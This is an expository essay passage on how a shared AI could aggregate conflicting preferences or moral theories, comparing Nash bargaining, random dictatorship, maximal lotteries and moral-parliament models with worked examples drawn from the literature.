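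The Nash product also needs a zero point, which acts as an implicit fallback, but comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhong and colleagues set the zero point by adding the same constant to every reward, large enough to keep all the totals positive. They acknowledge that a different constant can lead to a different policy. For Ana and Ben, adding 1 to both utilities moves the Nash share from 0.667 to 0.699, and adding 10 moves it to 0.739. As the constant grows, the Nash solution approaches the utilitarian one, so a developer who picks a large constant for mathematical convenience gives up most of the protection the product was supposed to provide.

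Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a small simulation with 24 parties in three clusters. The method came closer to the best Nash product than separate or pooled estimates did, and it also did better than the pooled model on the parties' average and for the worst-off party. They built the simulation so that the clusters disagreed, and it didn't involve training a language model.

Evidence from training is still indirect. *GTAlign* (2025) trained assistants on rewards that combined two welfare scores, one for the user and one for the model itself. Multiplying the scores improved overall welfare by an average of 7.2% across tasks compared with adding them. The experiment therefore didn't involve people who disagreed with one another.

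*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) uses simulated agents to compare training settings selected for the highest total reward with settings selected for the highest Nash score, a version of the Nash product that includes an added constant. In a game where agents must keep a shared resource clean in order to harvest apples, the setting with the highest total produced 1,405 apples and a Nash score of 65. The setting with the highest Nash score produced 1,353 apples and scored 270, so the division was far more even and the harvest was about 4% smaller. In another game, selecting for the Nash score made some agents equal by lowering their output to that of an ordinary learner with no social preferences. With one type of learner, the setting with the highest Nash score still left an agent with nothing.

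Wojtowicz and colleagues used real preferences, but calculated the effects of each rule rather than retraining a language model. One of their four data sets contains 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers. Maximising total welfare left some of these people worse off than they would have been with a model that answered at random. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum removed that harm but lowered average welfare, and the loss grew as the minimum rose. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people whose preferences were hard to satisfy without lowering everyone else's welfare. The study did not test the Nash product, which would also have given those people extra weight.

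A developer may have to choose how much weight to give each party before training begins. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function to decide whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. If the developer collects few comparisons from a party, the estimate of that party's reward function will be poor, and a rule that multiplies or adds the estimates can't correct for that afterwards.

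## Why not draw lots instead of compromising?

Ana and Ben could skip the bargaining and use random dictatorship to make the decision, instead of keeping it as a fallback. A lottery would then decide whose favourite policy the AI carries out. The odds can be equal, or they can follow population or credence, as in proportional chances voting, which a moral parliament can use to decide. The draw needs no fallback, so Ana can't improve her odds by threatening to sabotage Ben's computers. It also needs no common scale, because the designer only has to know each party's favourite policy.

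### Nothing to gain from lying

A lottery gives parties no reason to misreport their favourites. If it picks Ben, the AI does what he asked for, so a false report can only hurt him. If it picks Ana, his report makes no difference. Under the Nash solution, however, a false report could raise his share of the capacity from a third to a half.

According to Brandt, Lederer and Romen's summary, Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorships are the only rules that never reward a lie and never select an option when another is better for everybody. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that asking people for utilities instead of rankings adds no other truthful rules, as long as the rule must pick an option if everyone likes it best.

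These theorems assume that people may have any preferences. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) describes a rule that selects an option if nearly everyone ranks it first, and otherwise draws lots. This rule is truthful for people who like their favourite much more than their second choice. But if some people are almost indifferent between their top two options, no efficient and truthful rule can be much more decisive than the draw. *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere* (2026) represents each person's ideal as a point on a sphere and finds that truthful compromise becomes possible in four or more dimensions, but only if the rule is allowed to be inefficient in some of the more complicated disagreements.

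A designer could also give Ana and Ben half the capacity each without asking them anything. Nobody can manipulate that rule, and it is better for Ben than the draw. Gibbard's theorem excludes it because it ignores unanimous wishes. If both wanted the AI to work only on Ana's projects, the rule would still reserve half the capacity for Ben's.

### What the draw costs Ana and Ben

A fair draw for the whole capacity is worth 0.5 on average to both Ana and Ben. An even split is also worth 0.5 to Ana, but it is worth 0.71 to Ben because his returns diminish. If Ben took a guaranteed quarter of the capacity, he would do as well as in the draw, and Ana would have 0.75 instead of 0.5.

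Both possible results of the draw are efficient, since neither leaves capacity unused. Ana and Ben can see the waste only before the draw, when they compare the lottery with a definite split. In Gibbard's theorem, efficiency depends on the results, so the draw counts as efficient.

### When the Nash solution is a lottery too

Suppose the AI can carry out only two plans, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to Ana and Ben, and the fallback is the worst point, (0, 0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the Nash solution is then the random dictatorship itself. If the AI runs Ana's plan with probability q, her expected gain is q and Ben's is 1 − q. With a weight of p on Ana and 1 − p on Ben, the Nash solution maximises

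q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p),

which peaks at q = p. With equal weights, the AI tosses a fair coin.

A different fallback can change this. If failed talks would leave Ana at −1 and Ben at 0, the product with equal weights is (1 + q)(1 − q). This is largest at q = 0, so the AI runs Ben's plan for certain.

We now add a third plan, worth 0.7 to each of them, and return the fallback to (0, 0). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution selects this plan outright whenever Ana's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Each pair in the table lists Ana's expected utility first.

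| Ana's weight | Random dictatorship | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.23 |

Above 0.7, the Nash solution mixes the third plan with Ana's favourite. Ana gets what she could expect from the draw, and Ben gets more than twice what he could expect from it.

If there are two parties and each one's fallback is what it would get from the other's favourite plan, the Nash solution never leaves either worse off than the draw. The Nash solution maximises a weighted sum of their gains, in which each party's gain is multiplied by its bargaining weight divided by its Nash gain. That sum is 1 at the Nash solution, so it can't exceed 1 under Ana's favourite plan, where only Ana gains. Her Nash gain is therefore at least her bargaining weight times her maximum gain, which is her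 expected gain from the draw.

A compromise may be possible only when several decisions are considered together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal confidence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to preventing human extinction or to helping homeless people. The choice about the money matters most under the utilitarian theory, while the choice about killing matters most under the common-sense theory.

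| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny draws lots, whether once or separately for each decision, the expected value is 0 under both theories. A Nash bargain over both decisions together yields 9 under each theory. But if she bargains over one decision at a time, the Nash solution is a coin toss for each decision, so the average is again 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this difference against the Nash solution, since it is arbitrary which decisions Jenny treats as one. For a shared AI, the difference is a reason to bargain over the whole policy instead of settling disputes as they come up.

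### When is there anything to compromise on?

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask when two moral views can share resources with little loss to either. The best case is a "hybrid good", which serves both views at once. For example, if some people valued only bliss and others mainly wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise, and each side would get much more of what it values than it would from half the resources. Compromise also works well when the parties want different things, such as galaxies in different places, or when one side wants its share soon and the other can wait.

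The gains from compromise are much smaller if the value each view gets grows in proportion to the resources it controls and each view has its own very particular best use for them. If this were true of Ana and Ben, a 60% chance of all the capacity would be worth as much to Ana as 60% of it, and the same would hold for Ben's 40%, so neither would lose anything on average by drawing lots.

People with similar views may therefore have less to trade than people with very different ones. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, two people care about worship but worship different gods, and a third cares about the environment. Each worshipper can probably gain more by trading with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper, because no single act of worship serves both gods.

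Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect great wealth to make such proportional preferences more common, because people will already have met their easily satisfied wants. If they are right, the case for bargaining rather than drawing lots is stronger for an AI that divides today's resources than for one that divides galaxies.

### One model in place of the lottery

Carrying out a random dictatorship doesn't require a separate AI for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues study models that choose between two answers to each question, and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the answers' features. For each question, they multiply the difference between the two answers' features by the model's probability of giving the first answer minus one half. They define the model's impact as the average of these products over all the questions it will face. Two models with the same impact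 give everyone the same expected welfare.

A random dictatorship draws lots to choose one person's ideal model. Its impact is the average of the impacts of everyone's ideal models, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn. A single model can match this average because its answers are partly random. If 60% of people want one answer and 40% the other, for instance, the model can give the first answer 60% of the time. An exact match is impossible only when the average lies on the edge of what any model could achieve, as it does when everyone agrees about every question. Even then, a single model can come as close as the designer likes.

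Ordinary RLHF can produce such a model without anyone intending it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this assuming that people label consistently, each question is as common in training as in use, and the model keeps the probabilities it has learned. Each person's chance of being picked then equals their share of the labels, provided that share is the same for every question. A developer who hires more labellers from one country therefore raises the chance that someone from that country is picked.

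With three or more answers, pooled comparisons may not be enough to work out which answers the lottery should pick. In the earlier example of pooled training, half of the people rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, and the lottery should pick A or C. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but the lottery should pick B or C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that no method that learns only from pooled comparisons can implement a random dictatorship in general.

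Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to calculate how much total welfare would be lost by drawing lots with equal odds instead of maximising that total. They defined welfare as the improvement over answering at random.

| Choices about | Welfare lost by the draw | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
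| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The draw loses more welfare where majorities are narrower, and in theory it can lose almost all of it. If 99 people slightly prefer one answer and one person desperately needs the other, the draw will almost always follow the 99. The four data sets don't contain such extreme cases, though the food data come from only 19 people. When the calculations assumed that people choose consistently, the draw spread welfare more evenly than maximising the sum or pooled RLHF did, but some people in the chatbot data still ended up worse off than they would have been with random answers.

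These percentages depend on adding up different people's welfare, on a scale inferred from their choices. Someone who favours drawing lots because it avoids comparing people's welfare can reject the percentages. That person would find it harder to dismiss the loss in Ana and Ben's case, because the even split there is better for Ben and no worse for Ana, whatever units are used to measure each one's welfare.

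### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery also picks an option at random, but bases the chances on majority votes between pairs of options. The margin of one option over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against any other option or lottery is never negative.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing RLHF with maximal lotteries. In one of its examples, two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. A random dictatorship has a 60% chance of picking blue and a 40% chance of picking red. The maximal lottery always picks blue, because blue beats each other colour by three votes to two. Standard RLHF would favour red, which wins the most comparisons in total. If three people's rankings form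 a cycle, so that each colour beats one of the others and loses to the other, the maximal lottery gives each colour a one-third chance.

Maximal lotteries can let a majority take everything, whereas a random dictatorship always gives a minority some chance. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that maximal lotteries fail even a weak requirement that groups receive influence in proportion to their size. They also lack random dictatorship's protection against lying. According to Brandt and colleagues, no rule with that protection always picks an option that beats every other by majority vote.

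Maximal lotteries are little help in a dispute between two parties with equal votes. Ana and Ben rank their three plans in opposite orders, so every pair is a tie and every lottery is maximal. The rule therefore can't single out the compromise plan, which is worth 0.7 to each of them. If a third party ranked the plans as Ana does, Ana's favourite would win outright and Ben would get 0.

Maximal lotteries are attractive mainly because they need only the pooled comparisons that developers already collect. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that a training method called Nash learning from human feedback approximates them. The method uses Nash's idea of an equilibrium between competing players, not his bargaining solution. Halpern and colleagues also describe a sense in which maximal lotteries are optimal, based on how much welfare a rule may lose when it uses only comparisons.

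*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes in who votes can sharply change the result of a maximal lottery. In its example, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, by the same margin. If 51% of voters are English speakers, the maximal lottery picks model 1 for certain. At 49%, it gives models 1 and 3 about a 49.5% chance each. In a random dictatorship, replacing 2% of the voters can't shift any option's chance by more than two percentage points.

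The same problem appears in votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The maximal lottery put all its probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much worse in some languages than in others. Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the lottery that does best under the least favourable mix of voters. That lottery spread the probability over four models and raised the win rate in the worst-served language group.

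### A draw that happens only once

A fair draw treats Ana and Ben equally beforehand, but afterwards one of them has the whole AI and the other has nothing. If Ben lost, his complaint would be that he has no share of an AI meant to serve both of them. He couldn't complain that the designer ignored his dislike of risk, because his utility already takes account of it.

Ana can reply that he had the same chance as she did. This is a good answer when the AI can carry out only one of two plans, and the Nash solution would have been the same draw. But if the AI could have divided its capacity in a way they both preferred to the draw, her answer is a poor one.

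In the intermediate case, both parties value a resource in exact proportion to their share of it. The Nash solution then ranks splitting the resource and drawing lots for it equally, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard as a defect. They describe a donor who is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more and wants to divide his budget. They suspect that people like him would not be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. They consider the defence that if many donors each tossed a coin, the total would be divided anyway, but they don't think this settles what one donor should do.

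That defence is weaker still for a single AI with a permanent target, because no other draws can even out the result. If Ana and Ben instead drew lots for the capacity on each of 100 days, Ana would almost certainly win between 40 and 60 of them. If Ben cares only about his total over the period, these draws are worth about 0.71 to him, as much as an even split. But if his returns diminish within each day, so that a win on one day can't make up for a loss on another, he still averages only 0.5. A model that randomises each answer separately makes even more draws, but this doesn't help with a decision it makes only once.

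A single draw also gives every party some chance of doing whatever it likes to the others. If ten parties have equal odds and one of them wants something worth −100 to each of the other nine, each of the nine loses 10 on average from that possibility alone. To reduce this risk, the parties could bargain and draw lots only if they fail to agree, or they could restrict what the winner may choose.

For example, Ana and Ben could agree that the winner must set x between 0.25 and 0.75. The loser would then keep a quarter of the capacity. Ben's average would rise from 0.5 to 0.68, and Ana's would stay at 0.5. The winner would still have no reason to lie, because the limits don't depend on what anyone reports. But someone has to choose those limits, and the tighter they are, the closer the draw comes to a compromise imposed by the designer.

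## How would a moral parliament decide?

In a moral parliament, the prospect of a random draw pushes delegates towards a compromise. Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, which he developed with Toby Ord, in *Moral uncertainty: towards a solution?* (2009). Each moral theory gets seats in proportion to a person's credence in it, or how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote.

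Bostrom gives the example of a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the total amount of happiness. Her parliament mostly backs selfish choices, but it makes concessions on the issues that matter most to the utilitarian delegates. She might live for herself and still give part of her income to research on existential risk. Bostrom called the model a metaphor that left many details open.

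Newberry and Ord turned the moral parliament into a procedure. The parliament has 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. Before voting, they can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote per motion. The delegates believe the parliament uses proportional chances voting, under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, but it actually adopts whichever option gets the most votes.

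Expecting a draw gives a majority a reason to bargain. Under ordinary majority rule, a theory's 60 delegates can ignore the other 40. If those 60 expect a draw, every vote against them adds a percentage point to the chance of an outcome they dislike. The three plans from the discussion of lotteries were worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two theories. If the theories have 60 and 40 delegates and each side votes for its favorite plan, the draw is worth 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other, so both do better by voting for the plan worth 0.7 to each. Counting the votes in the ordinary way at the end avoids the risk that a real draw picks an option almost nobody supports.

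### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence between four moral views.

| Moral view | Delegates | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | Pork pie |
| Animals such as pigs count too, but clams hardly do | 30 | Linguine |
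| All animals count, including clams | 10 | Curry |
| Eating pork is always forbidden | 20 | Linguine, curry |

If Kira followed the view she finds most likely, she would order the pie, although she is 60% confident that ordering it is wrong. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. Sixty delegates firmly oppose the pie and ten firmly oppose the linguine, but none strongly objects to the curry.

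This verdict seems to depend on there being more than one dinner. With only one, the 40 human-welfare delegates have no reason to switch to the curry, which they rank last, because a random draw would give them a 40% chance of getting their favourite dish. The 30 delegates who care about pigs but not clams also slightly prefer the linguine to the curry. If everyone votes for a favourite and the 20 no-pork delegates all pick the curry, the pie wins with 40 votes, against 30 each for the linguine and the curry.

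The delegates are likely to choose curry if they can also trade votes on other decisions. The human-welfare delegates lose little when Kira eats a duller meal, so they would vote for curry in return for support on a decision that matters more for human welfare. Newberry and Ord allow such trades, which make the result depend partly on how much each theory has at stake in a decision, compared with the other decisions its delegates care about.

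### The rule it competes with

The main rival to a moral parliament is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for it according to that theory. For each option, the person multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. This is the utilitarian sum with theories in place of people and credences as weights.

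The rule needs a common scale for comparing the theories. One theory might forbid eating pork absolutely while another weighs the pig's suffering against the diner's pleasure, and it's unclear how to compare a broken prohibition with an amount of pleasure. Normalisation, described earlier for people's utilities, provides a common scale by convention.

Even with a common scale, a very unlikely theory can determine a choice if the stakes would be enormous were it true. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe a donor who is almost certain that she should pay for malaria nets, which would save one child's life. She has also seen evidence that another charity converts people to a religion that promises to save them from eternal damnation. Suppose she thinks the religion has a one in a million chance of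 being true, but that if it is true, saving a soul is worth as much as saving a billion lives. The expected value of saving one soul is then a thousand lives, so maximizing expected value would send all her money to the religious charity. In a parliament, the religion would get one seat in a million, however high its delegates claimed the stakes were.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that fanaticism may not always be a mistake. Suppose someone has 40% credence that eating meat is as bad as cannibalism, and her only reason to eat it is that she slightly prefers the taste. She should probably give it up. A rule that ignored stakes altogether would get this case wrong.

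Newberry and Ord add that maximising expected choiceworthiness is biased towards extremes. If two options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to two theories, the rule never selects a compromise worth (0.4, 0.4), whatever weights it uses. They suggest that a parliament could, but their preferred voting method seems to exclude the compromise too. If each side votes for its favourite, the random draw's expected values for the two theories add up to 1, while the compromise's values add up to only 0.8, so at least one side does better by refusing the compromise. For both sides to want a compromise, its value must average more than 0.5 across the two theories.

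### A product weighted by credence

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and keep the bargaining. They choose the policy with the largest Nash product, with each theory's credence as an exponent. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, utilities u₁ and u₂ and fallbacks d₁ and d₂, this is the policy that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

The same policy maximises p₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂ − d₂). The only difference from expected choiceworthiness is that this formula adds up the logarithms of the gains over the fallback instead of the utilities. As with people's utilities, changing one theory's units doesn't affect the result, so multiplying all of a theory's utilities by a million gives it no extra influence.

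Dividing a theory into near-identical versions doesn't change the result either, because x^0.06 × x^0.04 = x^0.10. It can change the result if we simply follow the likeliest theory. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Her likeliest single theory is egoism, at 10% against 9% for each version of utilitarianism.

Maximising the product limits fanaticism but doesn't rule it out. As described earlier, a theory with 1% credence can get its favourite option outright if the fallback is bad enough by the other theory's standards.

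### Jenny's two choices

Maximizing the product can also lead to different actions depending on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. In the earlier example of Jenny, bargaining over both decisions together led to a compromise in which she lets the two people die and gives the money to prevent extinction. Bargaining over each decision separately led to two coin tosses, which leave a one-in-four chance that she kills the one person and funds the homeless, an outcome worth −9 under both theories.

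The joint compromise doesn't depend on Jenny's credences being equal. If the fallback is the worst efficient outcome for each theory, the compromise gives each theory a gain of 19, while each theory's favourite package gives it a gain of 20 and the other theory nothing. Under the compromise, each theory gives up one unit on the decision it cares less about to gain 19 on the other. The product selects the compromise outright as long as Jenny's credence in utilitarianism is between 5% and 95%.

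Maximising expected choiceworthiness recommends the same compromise whether Jenny's decisions are taken together or one at a time. With the numbers in her table and equal credences, killing the one person gains 1 under utilitarianism and loses 19 under common sense, so it lowers the sum whatever she does with the money. A sum, unlike a product, can be maximised one decision at a time when the decisions are independent.

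### Why the contest stays open

If the rival method gives both theories' utilities the same range, it often picks the same plan as the Nash product. The table compares the two methods on three plans, with the worst point as the fallback. Listing the value to the first theory and then to the second, the plans are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1).

| Credence in the first theory | Nash product | Expected choiceworthiness, equal ranges |
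|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.80, 0.47 | 1, 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.90, 0.23 | 1, 0 |

Like the product, the rival selects the compromise whenever the credence is between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, it selects the plan that the more probable theory ranks highest, and the other theory gets nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that the Nash product is a good way to protect the less likely theory, because it protects how well that theory does on average, not how well it actually does. Suppose one policy always gives 2 to the first theory and 1 to the second, while another tosses a coin to decide which theory gets 2 and which gets 1. With equal credences, both policies have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. Leaving out the equal exponents, the Nash product is higher for the coin toss (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) than for the fixed policy (2 × 1 = 2), although one theory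 still ends up with 1 however the coin lands.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 working paper that bargaining was inferior, because of this attitude to risk and the problem illustrated by Jenny. In the version they published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they call it an open question which approach is better. That seems right, because doubting that the theories share any scale is a good reason to switch to bargaining, but people who are confident about normalisation and untroubled by fanaticism have little reason to do so.

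### Giving each theory a budget

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining by changing what happens when negotiations fail. Their model, the Moral Marketplace Theory, gives each theory a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it. Each theory's representative can spend that share alone or make contracts with the others. If the representatives fail to agree, each spends its own theory's share.

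Many donors already divide their money in this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the funder Open Philanthropy, which allocates resources among several "worldviews". Expected choiceworthiness rarely supports such a division. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the less effective dollar does one unit of good on each theory, a dollar for deworming has an expected value of 3.4 and a dollar for soup kitchens 2.6, so on expected choiceworthiness she should give all her money to deworming. In the marketplace she gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

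In another case, Procreation, dividing the money would waste it. A donor has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. One charity helps people have children, another provides contraception, and a third distributes malaria nets. Each number in the table is the value of giving all her money to one charity.

| Charity | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
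|---|---|---|
| Fertility | 10 | −10 |
| Contraception | −10 | 10 |
| Malaria nets | 3 | 3 |

If each representative spends half the money on its favourite charity, the effects cancel out and both get 0. Under the Nash solution they sign a contract to spend everything on nets, which is worth 3 to each.

Credence affects the result only by changing the fallback, because this version multiplies the gains without exponents. If the donor has 60% credence in utilitarianism, separate spending is worth 2 to the utilitarian representative and −2 to the other. Under the Nash solution, about 12% of the money goes to the fertility charity and 88% to nets. This split is worth 3.8 to the utilitarian representative and 1.4 to the other, so both do better than with separate spending.

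A representative with nothing to offer the others can't influence them. Suppose George has 10% credence in a theory that requires him to give his savings to save a child's life, and 90% in a common-sense theory that permits him either to do that or to buy a car. The demanding theory's representative has nothing to offer the common-sense one, which is indifferent to how its share is spent. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may give everything, or may give a tenth and spend the rest on the car. They count it as an advantage that a small credence in a demanding theory doesn't dictate how he lives. But giving everything would be better under one theory and no worse under the other, so their conclusion permits an inefficient choice. The Nash product can't rule it out, because the common-sense theory's gain is zero whatever George does.

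### Decisions that nobody can divide

Some decisions can't be made by dividing a budget. In a thought experiment called Mining Safari, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the others. If nobody blocks either, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. The person deciding has equal credence in two views associated with the philosophers Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan. In the example, a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's on Singer's view and a quarter as much on Kagan's.

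| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 |
| Partly block both, which kills all the animals | 0 | 0 |

For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket in place of a budget. An even chance of deciding which shaft to block is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Both do better by agreeing to block neither. (Kaczmarek and colleagues value that option at 16 and 8, although the survivors they describe add up to 18 and 9. The bargain is the same with either pair.)

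The lottery is harder to accept when there is no middle option. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. The lottery gives her a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. In their alternative, the theories still negotiate as if the lottery will decide, but the person takes the action most likely to win it, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament, so she doesn't push the man.

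### Cycles and bad packages

Majority votes in a moral parliament can form a cycle, so that every option loses to some other option. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. One theory's delegates rank the options A, B, C, another's rank them B, C, A, and the third's rank them C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two-thirds to one-third. If the parliament first votes between two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of votes can make any of the three win.

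Newberry and Ord consider this a serious defect, but one that is nearly unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism. They cite a result by Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty has at least one of three faults: it is reckless about tiny chances of enormous gains, it is too timid about them, or it allows its rankings to form cycles. The Nash product avoids cycles if the fallback stays fixed, because each policy then has a single score, but it can't avoid them if the fallback changes with the list of options.

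Separate votes can also produce a package that is worse under every theory than passing nothing. Suppose delegates for the same three theories vote on three proposals. Each proposal scores −10 under a different theory and +1 under the other two. All three pass by two-thirds to one-third, and the package scores 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 under every theory. If the delegates had considered the proposals together, they would have agreed to reject them all.

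The obvious remedy is to bargain over everything at once. For a person, this would mean comparing complete plans for the rest of her life, which Newberry and Ord consider impractical. They recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more definite rule, that the parliament should choose among the plans the person can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so under this rule she should choose the compromise.

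Under this rule, an upgrade that let a shared AI compare larger packages would also require it to bargain over them, which could change its verdict even if the theories, credences and facts stayed the same. The change would usually help, since larger packages leave more room for trade, but principals who had approved the earlier verdicts might not expect it.

### Which rules should the parliament use?

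Real parliaments differ in how they vote and set their agendas, and political theorists haven't agreed on which arrangement is best. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the ideal moral parliament may be about as hard as working out how to govern a state.

The description of a moral parliament is flexible enough to cover rival methods. If the largest party has absolute power, the parliament follows the theory the person thinks most likely. If delegates approve every option their theory permits and can't make deals, it selects the option most likely to be permissible. If they score each option honestly and the highest total wins, it maximises expected choiceworthiness. Newberry and Ord see this flexibility as useful for comparing the methods, though they recognise that it could leave the parliament with little content of its own. A designer who promises to install a "moral parliament"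 therefore says little about what the AI will do unless they also specify the parliament's rules.

### Delegates who must not know the rules

Newberry and Ord's own version is stranger, because its delegates have to be wrong about how it works. They expect a draw to decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes always wins. With 60 delegates against 40 and the three plans, the majority accepts the plan worth 0.7 because it expects only 0.6 from a draw. If it knew the actual rule, it could insist on its favourite plan and get 1.

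Newberry and Ord reply that the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't know. This works for a person running the parliament in her head, because she deceives nobody. But it weakens the claim that the theories' representatives would agree to the result, since they would do so only under a false belief.

The deception also protects a minority only when a compromise exists. If the parliament must choose between two plans, each worth 1 to one group and 0 to the other, the 60 delegates and the 40 have nothing to trade. The larger group wins every time, as it would under majority rule, whereas a real draw would give the minority a 40% chance. To protect minorities in these cases, a designer has to actually hold the draw or let the delegates bargain over more decisions.

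### Parliaments in software

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, by Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), was an early attempt to put moral uncertainty into a learning system. They trained agents in simple simulated trolley problems and had moral theories vote on what the agents should do.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities made a later program. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes a version that divides a health budget. A user describes each worldview by how much weight it gives to children, future people, autonomy and so on. Experts estimate how each project's benefits divide along the same dimensions. For example, 10% of the benefits of antiviral drugs go to children, 20% to adults and 70% to the elderly. A "rule of rescue" worldview, which favours people in immediate danger, gives these groups weights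 of 1, 0.4 and 0.6, so 60% of the drugs' benefits count on this dimension. The utilitarian worldview's weights are 0.42, 1 and 0.13, so 33% count.

The program then applies one of eight decision methods. Clatterbuck and colleagues gave six invented worldviews equal representation and had them choose among five responses to COVID-19.

| Method | What the parliament funds |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Vaccine research only |
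| Borda count (points for each worldview's ranking) | Vaccine outreach only |
| Approval voting | Vaccine research and outreach |
| Each worldview spends a sixth of the budget | A wider mix, with nothing for enforcing mask rules |
| Best result for the least satisfied worldview | A very even division among the projects |

The worldviews and projects were the same throughout, so the differences come entirely from the rules. Expected choiceworthiness gave all the money to research because two of the six worldviews favoured it so strongly. Only half of the voters approved of the allocation that won the approval vote. When Clatterbuck and colleagues assumed that each additional dollar achieved less than the one before, all the methods divided the money more evenly.

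These are demonstrations with hypothetical participants. Clatterbuck and colleagues also assumed that every project had the same total effect, but how those effects differ is one of the main things a real health department would need to know. The program treats moral considerations as amounts to add up, so it has trouble representing a theory that forbids something absolutely.

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose "Automated Parliaments", in which language models act as the delegates. Each delegate represents a theory and consists of three models. One writes an answer to a moral question, another edits the other delegates' answers, and a third scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the theory. Each answer passes through every other delegate's editor in turn. The system then weights the scores by credence, adds them up and selects the answer with the highest total.

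In Newberry and Ord's terms, this last step is expected choiceworthiness. The editing may produce compromises, because the designers would reward editors for answers that other delegates score highly. But the problem of comparing scales still arises, because a theory whose model gives extreme scores has more influence than one whose model gives moderate scores.

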